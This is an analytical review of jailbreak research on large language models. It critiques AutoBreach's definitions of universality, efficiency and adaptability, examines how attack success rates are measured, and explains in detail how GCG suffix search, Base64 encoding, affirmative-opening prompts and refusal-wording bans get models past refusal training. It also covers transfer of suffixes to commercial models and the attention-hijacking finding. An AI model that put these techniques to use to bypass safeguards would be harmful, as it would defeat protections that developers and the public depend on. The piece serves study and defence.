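# Jailbreak attacks on large language models: are earlier methods too narrow, too slow and too dependent on handwork?

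## What a jailbreak is and how attacks are scored

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which their developers train to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT came out. Researchers soon began studying them too, because weaknesses have to be found before developers can fix them.

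In *AutoBreach*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier jailbreaks for covering too narrow a range of requests, taking too many attempts and relying on people to write them by hand. Most of the evidence on these criticisms consists of percentages, which mean little unless the reader knows what an attack must overcome and what the researchers counted.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

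Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. During this stage, called pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much that nobody set out to teach it. Developers then train it to follow instructions. In safety training, which comes next, human raters or another AI model applying written principles give feedback on the model's answers, and further training makes the approved kind of answer more likely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes safety training as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it.

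Safety training works well against plain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 undisguised harmful requests to two leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. Developers also have to avoid refusing harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports both safer answers to unsafe requests and fewer needless refusals of harmless ones.

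A chat model receives the user's message as part of a longer prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout, in which a system prompt comes first, then the user's message, then a marker where the answer begins. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, so a bookshop's might tell the model to help with orders and reply in French. Someone using the bookshop's website controls only the user's message. A programmer who uses the same model through an API, which lets one program call another, can often write the system prompt too, and some published attacks require this. Wei and colleagues' definition of an attack rules out writing the system prompt, and Chen and colleagues left it unchanged so that AutoBreach would also work on public websites.

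### The layers around the model

Most large commercial services now supplement refusal training with safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the service passes a request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, when a classifier detects a safeguarded biology task. Anthropic also released the model underneath Fable 5 to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Much of the protection therefore sits outside the model, and the company can switch it on or off for different customers.

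Classifiers also flag some harmless requests by mistake. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses.

Other layers depend on the customer or work after the fact. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers document, distinguishes classifiers on the provider's own servers from "guardrails" for which OpenAI supplies the scaffolding and the customer writes the rules. Two businesses can therefore offer the same model with quite different protection. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may respond to a bannable offence by disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers can also monitor the model's internal computations,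 but warns that monitoring methods have substantial limitations.

This affects how widely an experiment's results apply. A researcher who runs a freely downloadable model on a university computer is testing refusal training and perhaps a system prompt. The same attack on a commercial service may also have to get past a classifier, and an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may lose their account before one works.

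### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and most later work starts from them.

They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two. Suppose the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with an eager, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. After that phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed to something rarely decline in the next sentence. To test whether the phrase itself mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a bare greeting, and GPT-4's compliance rate fell from 22% to 6%. Another of their attacks forbade the usual wording of a refusal and got answers to 25% of requests. When they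 reversed those rules, the figure was zero.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities do. Pretraining uses a large and varied collection of text, while safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them presumably in ordinary prose. The standard illustration is Base64, an encoding that represents data as plain characters and makes ordinary text look like gibberish. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but it had probably seen few if any examples of refusing a request in that form. It complied with 34% of the encoded requests. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it could not decode the input. This suggests that better models will not fix the problem by themselves, since safety training has to cover each new ability.

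Blocking one kind of attack did not stop the others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded. Combining attacks made them more effective: on GPT-4, the agreeable opening, the ban on refusal wording and Base64 scored 22%, 25% and 34% separately, and 56% together.

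The two causes hold up well as a working explanation, but they cannot be used to predict which attack will work on which model. The comparisons with altered prompts are good evidence that the specific wording matters. But Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either company's models, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

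### Families of attack and kinds of access

Four families account for most of the methods in the literature:

- **Token search.** A program appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping them until the model starts to comply. The string often looks like nonsense.
- **Role-play.** The attacker wraps the request in a story, a persona or a pretended purpose.
- **Attacker models.** A second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and tries again.
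- **Rewriting rules.** A fixed procedure, such as a cipher or a translation into a rare language, turns any request into an attack.

These categories overlap. AutoBreach, for example, uses an attacker model to invent rewriting rules. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) divides the field differently, grouping attacker models with programs that breed new prompts from old ones, because both improve an attack step by step.

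The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the family of attack. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. Zou and colleagues' token search uses gradients to pick out promising swaps. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. Role-play, attacker models and rewriting rules can all work this way. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed their attacker-model method, PAIR, for black-box access. Token search can also be tried on closed models. Zou and colleagues found their strings on open models and then tried them on commercial ones, hoping that strings that fooled one model would fool another.

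### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and different judges can give very different rates for the same answers.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all requests for soup recipes. A tester collects 50 such requests, rewrites each one using the same rule, and gets usable recipes for 21 of them. The success rate is 21/50, or 42%.

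If the tester can look for a new rule whenever the old one fails, the attack might succeed on 24 more requests, for a total of 45 out of 50, or 90%. The score more than doubles with the same model and the same requests, only because the tester has more freedom.

Chen and colleagues measured the same two rates for AutoBreach on GPT-4 Turbo. The program succeeded on 90% of requests when it could search for a rule for each one, using up to 30 queries. When they took the rule that had needed the fewest queries and reused it on the other requests, it succeeded on 42%. Developers can use the per-request rate to estimate how likely a persistent attacker is to get one particular answer, and the reused-rule rate to estimate how much damage a single leaked attack could do once others start copying it. The reused-rule rate is also the one relevant to universality, which has its own formal definition.

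The per-request rate must be at least as high as the rate for a reused attack if the attacker can fall back on that attack, since any request on which it succeeds still counts. Researchers do not always allow this, so the per-request rate can be lower. Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and succeeded on 56%. A single string that they had optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The separate searches did not have the shared string to fall back on. Optimising on 25 requests at once may also have steered the search away from dead ends, though that is a guess.

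Some studies score attacks in a way that falls between these two, counting a request as jailbroken if any attack from a fixed set succeeds. On GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues' best short string succeeded on 47.4% of requests, and a long string made by joining three short ones succeeded on 79.6%. The rate was 86.6% when a request counted as jailbroken if any of the four strings worked.

The name of the measure hides this, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: it suggests a share of attacks, when it is really a share of goals achieved. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

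$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,\text{at least one of up to } K \text{ answers to request } i \text{ passes the judge}\,]$$

where *n* is the number of requests and the bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The *K* does a lot of work. If each attempt on a request has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 attempts, the most that PAIR makes on any request in Chao and colleagues' experiments. After 392 attempts, a number Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published comparison, it is 98%.

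Real attempts are seldom independent, but the effect also occurs in practice. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak and used a language model to judge the answers. The success rate was 0% with one answer per request and 50% with 100 answers per request.

### AdvBench and its 50 requests

Many of these percentages were measured on the same list of requests, AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It had two parts. The first was 500 harmful strings that an attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and the second was 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Later papers sometimes give other totals because, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), the collection has grown to 574 strings and 520 instructions.

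Many of the requests in AdvBench are near-duplicates. *LJ-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark built around US criminal law, finds 24 AdvBench questions about bombs, most of them nearly alike and often differing by only a word or two. An attack that works on one will probably work on similar ones, so results on the full list can make a narrow attack look broad. Chao and colleagues cut the list to 50 representative requests for this reason, and others adopted their selection, including Chen and colleagues for AutoBreach. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes the smaller set as still the most common benchmark in black-box work.

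A list of 50 requests takes few resources to run, but it gives a coarse score because each request is worth two percentage points. If the 50 were a random sample of everything an attacker might ask, a score of 21 out of 50 (42%) would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 56%. A gap of five or six points between two attacks on this list is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gap between 42% and 90% is far too wide for chance to explain.

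## Three properties an attacker wants, and the charge against earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues reason from the attacker's side. Finding a jailbreak takes money for queries, computing time or human attention, and an attacker wants as many harmful answers as possible in return. The attacker therefore wants universality, meaning that one attack works on many requests, so the same effort yields more answers. The attacker also wants efficiency, meaning that the attack takes few queries and so uses fewer resources. The third property is adaptability, meaning that the method can produce a replacement when developers learn of an attack and block it.

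Each of the three criticisms of earlier jailbreaks describes a missing property. A narrow attack lacks universality and a slow one lacks efficiency. A hand-built attack lacks adaptability, because someone has to invent another once the developer blocks it.

On this view, the older families of attack fail for different reasons. Role-play needs a new story for each request. Asking the model to imagine it is a writer may produce a threatening letter, but is no use for most other purposes. Ciphers and translations can be reused for different requests, but people designed them by hand, and a developer who recognises a fixed rule can filter it out. Token search needs no human author, but it needs white-box access and, according to Chen and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of queries. They tried to get all three properties at once with AutoBreach.

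The argument applies well to an attacker who wants many answers over a long period and pays for them. Someone who wants one answer today does not need universality or adaptability, and someone using a stolen account has little reason to limit the number of queries.

### The definitions in symbols and words

In the formal definitions, a rule *F*, which the paper calls a mapping rule, rewrites a request *x*. The target model *T* answers the rewritten request, and the judge gives the answer a score *S* from 1 to 10. Only a score of 10 counts as a jailbreak.

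Definition 1 covers universality. Suppose that *F* has succeeded on one request, $x_i$. The rule is universal if it also succeeds on every other request:

$$S(x_j,\, T(F(x_j))) = 10 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

The rule must also work on every interface, including the model's public website and the API. Suppose the rule spells words backwards, and the model is trained to refuse soup recipes. If the rule extracts a recipe for leek soup, Definition 1 requires it to extract recipes for the other 49 soups too, with full marks each time.

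Definition 2 covers adaptability. The developer updates *T* to *T′*, and the attacker's rule changes from *F* to *F′*. The definition requires the new rule to succeed on the new model:

$$S(x_i,\, T'(F'(x_i))) = 10$$

In the soup example, the developer has taught the model to refuse requests spelled backwards, but the attacker has found another rule that gets the leek soup recipe. Definition 1 therefore describes a single rule, while Definition 2 describes whatever process produces the rules.

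Efficiency has no formula, but Chen and colleagues sort attacks into three bands by number of queries: high efficiency for up to 10, mid for more than 20 and low for more than 50. They say that attacks with fewer queries take less computing and less money.

### How eight earlier attacks scored

They then graded eight earlier methods. Three are token searches, by Zou and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues. They class three others as role-play, namely DeepInception (Li and colleagues) and two methods driven by an attacker model, PAIR (Chao and colleagues) and TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues). The last two apply rewriting rules. Yuan and colleagues use ciphers, and Yong and colleagues translate prompts into languages with little training data.

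| Method | Family | Universal | Adaptable | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Token search | No | Yes | Low |
| Zhu and colleagues | Token search | No | Yes | Low |
| Jones and colleagues | Token search | No | Yes | Low |
| PAIR | Role-play | No | Yes | Mid |
| TAP | Role-play | No | Yes | Mid |
| DeepInception | Role-play | Yes | No | High |
| Yuan and colleagues | Rewriting rule | No | No | High |
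| Yong and colleagues | Rewriting rule | Yes | No | High |
| AutoBreach | Rewriting rule | Yes | Yes | High |

The grades fit the argument, since no earlier method has all three properties and the automatic ones are the slow ones. But several of the grades are hard to defend.

The "No" for Zou and colleagues is the most surprising, because their shared string worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoBreach gets a "Yes", although its rules worked on only 18% to 52% of requests across six targets in Chen and colleagues' reuse test. The two studies used different judges and requests, so the figures can't fairly show which attack is broader. Definition 1 also assumes black-box access, whereas Zou and colleagues used white-box access to search for their strings. If that explains the grade, the "No" reflects the attacker's access and is a poor measure of how many requests the attack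 covers.

The grades for DeepInception and the ciphers are just as odd. In the same reuse test, the ciphers did better than DeepInception on five of the six targets, yet DeepInception is graded "Yes" and the ciphers "No". This is probably because the original cipher attack wrote its own system prompt. That is a limitation, but again a different one from working on few requests.

### Where the definitions break down

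Definition 1 is too strict to be useful. Suppose a rule has an independent 99% chance of success on each request. On a list of 50 requests, its chance of succeeding on all 49 others is $0.99^{49}$, or about 61%. On a list of 500, it is below 1%. Whether the rule counts as universal therefore depends largely on the length of the tester's list. AutoBreach's own rules fail too, since the best of them missed almost half of the requests. The percentage of requests a rule works on is more informative, because a rule that works on 98% of requests fails the definition just as one that works on 2% does.

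Definition 2 has the opposite fault, because it requires only that a working rule exist after the update, with no limit on how long the search takes or who does it. If Yuan and colleagues spent six months designing a new cipher by hand, and it worked, they would satisfy the formula. The "No" they receive is based on the surrounding text, where Chen and colleagues require automatic updates within an acceptable number of queries. Those are the two conditions that matter, and the definition omits both. A testable version would set a query budget, rule out human help, and record what share of the lost successes the method recovers after an update. The paper's main experiments do not include such a test. They try rules from one model on another, which measures transfer because the rules stay the same.

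The efficiency bands give no grade to an attack that takes between 11 and 20 queries. AutoBreach itself falls in this range, with an average of 12.56 queries on Llama-2. A bigger problem is that the bands grade some attacks on the queries needed to find them and others on the queries needed to use them. Zou and colleagues get "Low" because finding a string takes so many queries, although anyone who has the string can reuse it with one query per request. The ciphers get "High" because using them takes few queries, and the hours spent designing them do not count.

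Counting queries to the target also leaves out work done elsewhere. AutoBreach has a second language model vet each rule before the target sees it, which reduces queries to the target but adds queries to the other model. An attacker who fears losing an account may still prefer this, but computing costs do not fall as much as the number of target queries does.

### Rival lists

Other researchers list different properties. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, say that the most valuable jailbreaks are black-box, universal and scale-adaptive. They value these properties because they want attacks that are more informative than one-off tricks and expose basic weaknesses in models, so that developers can make lasting repairs.

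They call a method universal if the attacker can insert any harmful request into a template by a simple procedure, without help from a person or another AI model. They call it scale-adaptive if it can produce effective attacks on weaker and stronger models alike. This is related to adaptability in AutoBreach, but it concerns differences in ability between targets, whereas Chen's definition concerns changes to one target over time. An attack could easily have one property and lack the other. For example, a cipher with adjustable difficulty might suit both small and large models until developers trained all of them to refuse it.

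The two papers also disagree about particular attacks. Huang and colleagues describe optimisation attacks such as token search as often universal, and the earlier ciphers as universal. Chen and colleagues mark both as not universal. Both papers agree about PAIR and TAP, which need feedback from the target to tailor each prompt.

Huang's list omits efficiency, which suits a method that uses such long prompts. A bijection-learning prompt teaches the target a made-up code before asking the harmful question in that code, and with ten teaching examples it is between 25,000 and 50,000 tokens long. Such a prompt still counts as one query, the same as a single line of text. In each paper, the proposed method is the only one that satisfies the whole list. That does not make either list wrong, but it is a reason to treat both as design goals and to look elsewhere for a neutral standard.

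### How many successes make an attack universal?

Huang's definition sets no minimum success rate. A template could count as universal because any request can be inserted into it, even if the model refused most of them.

FAR.AI tests the safeguards of commercial models. In its *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on 75% of requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, so a universal jailbreak needs 54 successes in one domain. (The report says "greater than" 75% in one place and "at least" 75% in another, which matters only if an attack scores exactly 54.) Half of the requests are technical and don't state a harmful purpose, and the other half are less technical but plainly harmful. An attack that succeeds on all 36 requests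 of one kind still needs 18 of the other.

They set a high bar of 75% partly because expert reviewers disagreed about how harmful or workable certain chemistry and explosives requests were. With that bar, a few doubtful requests should not decide the result.

The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated checks miss many real successes. An answer counts only if it passes three checks, for compliance, for relevance and for how much of the expected harmful content it contains. When Timm and colleagues compared these checks with human labels on 600 responses, the checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% on average and barely pass. They do not seem to be spread evenly, since the checks missed about a third of real successes in biology,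 yet ten attacks passed the threshold there on Grok 4.3. Even so, an attack that scores a little below 75% may well work on far more requests than its score suggests.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), uses the word in a third way. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific information. The definition gives no percentage. For a contest with outside testers, the researchers chose ten forbidden questions and looked for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Unlike the other definitions, this one requires detail, so a jailbreak that drew a vague answer to every question would fail.

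Whether bijection learning counts as a universal attack depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 320 test requests of HarmBench, a public benchmark, and it succeeded on 276 of them (86.3%). That makes it universal by their own definition, as would a far lower score, and it also passes the 75% threshold. It fails Definition 1, under which a single refusal disqualifies an attack, because 44 requests were unsuccessful. On GPT-4o it succeeded on 59.1% of requests, so there it meets only Huang's definition.

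The 86.3% figure also comes from allowing up to 20 tries per request, each with a newly generated code. Repeated tries more than doubled the success rate on every model, so a single try on Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have worked on fewer than half of the requests. FAR.AI tests fixed attacks, and a fixed version of this one would probably have missed the 75% bar as well. The comparison is rough because HarmBench covers other kinds of harm and FAR.AI scores each domain separately. Still, whether the attack clears 75% depends on whether it is defined as one code or as the procedure that generates the codes.

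### Why breadth matters to defenders

The reason to worry about universal jailbreaks in particular is that a serious harmful project usually takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give three conditions for an AI model to help a non-expert carry out a complex scientific process. The model must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check its answers. It must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. And its answers must be detailed and correct, since general knowledge is not enough for a technical procedure.

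The second condition is hard to meet with a narrow attack. Suppose a project needs ten answers and one attack, reused without changes, has the same independent chance of getting each. At 95%, the attacker gets all ten about 60% of the time. At 75%, that falls to 5.6%, and at 42%, the rate for AutoBreach's reused rule on GPT-4 Turbo, to about 1 in 5,900. Under these assumptions, even an attack that meets FAR.AI's threshold would usually fail to get all ten answers.

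However, this calculation overstates the strength of the defence, because an attacker who fails on one step can rephrase the question, switch to another attack or look the answer up. An attacker who can find new attacks with few queries also has little need for a universal one. AutoBreach averaged about three queries on GPT-4 Turbo when it could look for a new rule for each request, so ten searches at that rate would take about 30 queries. Universality matters most where each search takes many queries, or where repeated attempts are likely to get the account banned.

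Developers have built this distinction into their policies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which unblock behaviour that is probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. The company had a stake in the question, having argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a widely used model.

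The objection is that for some harms one answer is enough. A working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software is dangerous even if the jailbreak that produced it works for no other request. The argument about many steps applies to non-experts who need help throughout, but a trained chemist or programmer may be stuck on a single step.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks partly reflects this objection. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth. But the total sets only a minimum rating, which reviewers may raise if a specific output is severe enough to need its own response, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. The Frontier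 Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a similar scheme that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

Both schemes also consider whether the answer gives the attacker anything new, which AutoBreach's three properties leave out. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, it would have helped attackers a great deal. Finding it today gives them nothing, because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak gets the lowest rating on the scale.

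## Experiments with open models: searching for a suffix token by token

*AutoBreach* rates token search as adaptable but neither universal nor efficient. Most of the evidence on this family comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, and its descendants, of which *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30. The search takes a lot of computing but very few queries to the target. Some of the suffixes it finds work on nearly every request, but the suffixes are much less reliable on models other than the ones the attacker searched on.

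### How the search works

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. People had already tried asking for such an opening in plain words, but Zou and colleagues report that this had only marginal success. Their program instead searches for whatever tokens make that opening likely.

Suppose again that a model refuses to give soup recipes. For a request about leek soup, the program might aim for an answer that begins "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup". A complete recipe would be a poor target, because many different recipes would be acceptable and the suffix would be tied to that one request. The single word "Sure" is too short, because a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce it. Repeating the request in the opening keeps the answer on topic.

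The program measures its progress with a loss, a number that falls as the opening becomes more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y_m \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

Here *x* is the request, *s* is the suffix and *y* is the desired opening, which has *M* tokens. The loss is about 13.8 if the opening has a probability of one in a million, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two. A language model computes the probability of each next token anyway, so the program can calculate the loss without having the model write an answer.

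Lowering the loss is hard because an attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and can only swap it for another token. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single swaps, far too many to try at every step.

GCG uses gradients to narrow them down. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which is a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers gives an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change after the swap. One gradient computation yields all 640,000 estimates. They are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one, so the program tests a sample of the promising swaps properly:

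1. For each of the 20 positions, it lists the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each resulting suffix to find the true loss.
3. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again, for 500 steps in all.

An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tries swaps only there. GCG allows swaps at any position, which made it much more successful with the same number of trials. On a task where the model had to reproduce an exact harmful string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, and GCG succeeded 88% of the time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%.

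The program finds one suffix for many requests by adding up the losses and gradients for all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The same method extends to several models at once if they divide text into the same tokens, because their gradients can then be added together.

### What the 256,000 figure counts

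A search of 500 steps with 512 trials each takes 256,000 evaluations. Chen and colleagues list this number under "queries" in their results for Vicuna, compared with an average of 10.20 for AutoBreach. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, give 513,000 for a search on two models. The same arithmetic produces this total if each step also includes one gradient computation per model.

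The comparison with AutoBreach is misleading because these evaluations run on the attacker's own copy of an open model, so no company sees them, charges for them or can ban the attacker for them. Each one takes less computation than an ordinary query, since the model does not write an answer. Using the finished suffix on a commercial service takes one query per request.

Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. But anyone who can rent a good graphics processor can run a single search. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed an improved version of GCG at 5.7 seconds per step with 256 trials, so 500 steps would take about 48 minutes.

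Optimising a shared suffix on several requests together takes as much computing as a separate search for each, according to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025). For 25 requests, that would be up to 6.4 million evaluations, or somewhat fewer if the requests are added one at a time. The shared suffix therefore starts to save computing once the attacker uses it on more than 25 requests. Whether that happens depends on how well it works on requests that were not part of the search.

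### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues optimised a shared suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of new ones. A suffix they made the same way for Vicuna-7B worked on 98%.

The new requests came from AdvBench, however, so some may have been near-duplicates of the 25 used in the search. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) avoided this problem in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by using a 50-request version of AdvBench without the near-duplicates. They optimised suffixes on half of the requests and tested them on the other half and on four other collections, including one about hate speech. On the four models they highlight, the suffixes worked better on the unseen half than on the half used to optimise them. The suffixes worked almost as well on three of the other collections and less well on the fourth.

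But those four models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Meade and colleagues also tested models that had undergone preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. These models were far harder to attack. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat itself raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Two of three suffixes optimised jointly on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 drew no harmful answers from either.

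The 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat comes from one suffix, and another search might have gone much worse. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, ran GCG three times on the same model with 20 requests and got an average of 43.7% on 200 requests from HarmBench.

Suffixes optimised on just one request vary even more. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports one that worked on 93.1% of other requests to Mistral-7B, while on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B such suffixes worked on fewer than 1%. Compared with Zou and colleagues' 98%, the Vicuna figure suggests how much a search over 25 requests can help. The best suffix on Mistral had a fairly high loss, meaning it was not especially good at producing the opening it was optimised for. Suffixes worked on 30% of other requests after 10 search steps and on only 36% after 500.

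GCG can therefore produce suffixes that are universal in the ordinary sense, but an attacker cannot count on getting one from a given search or for a given model.

### Why some suffixes work so widely

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked inside models to find out why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. They optimised each of 1,200 suffixes on a single request to Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and then tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

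They explain this by attention, the mechanism by which a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last tokens before the answer are part of the chat layout and mark where the model should start replying. On a normal prompt, these tokens draw on the user's request. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that followed. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the link to the layout tokens, while blocking other links had much less effect.

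The suffix must do more through this link than get the model to open with "Sure". When the researchers wrote that opening into the answer themselves and blocked the link again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes.

They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last layout token. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the contribution of the harmful request fell almost to zero. The researchers call this hijacking. The model can still answer the request, but the signal that would normally lead to a refusal is weak by the time it starts to reply.

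Suffixes that jailbroke more requests tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and the share of requests jailbroken was 0.55 in the most informative layer. The correlation is moderate, so other factors must matter too. But the pattern also held among attempts the model refused, so hijacking is unlikely to be just a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

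Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to search for suffixes that work on more requests. They changed the loss so that the search also favoured suffixes that draw more attention from the layout tokens. Each search still used only one request and took no more computing than before. On average, the resulting suffixes worked on 20.9% of requests to Gemma2, up from 11.2%, and on 9.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, up from 2.1%. The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B was small, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

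They also compared ten such searches with one search over ten requests, which takes the same amount of compute. On Llama-3.1, 63% of the new suffixes beat the shared one. On Gemma2, only 6% did, and in one of three repetitions none did. An attacker would also have to test all ten to find the best one, though this takes little compute on their own copy of the model.

Defenders can use the same finding. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the layout tokens cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points or less. But the suffixes in this test came from searches on the undefended models, so an attacker who searched on the defended version might do better.

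### Using the suffix on another model

GCG depends on transfer to attack closed models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna models and on a mixture of Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, then tested them on commercial models with 388 requests. GPT-3.5 was the easiest target.

| Target (2023) | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
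| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures for PaLM-2, a Google model, are generous because the researchers generated eight answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any one of them was harmful. The figure for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained their model on ChatGPT's answers, which probably gave the two models shared weaknesses.

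When the search used four models, transfer to commercial models improved over the first half and then got worse, even though the loss kept falling slowly. The suffix was probably becoming too specialised to those four models.

GCG removes the need for a person to invent the attack, but a little handwork improved the results further. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused, and got nearly all of them answered.

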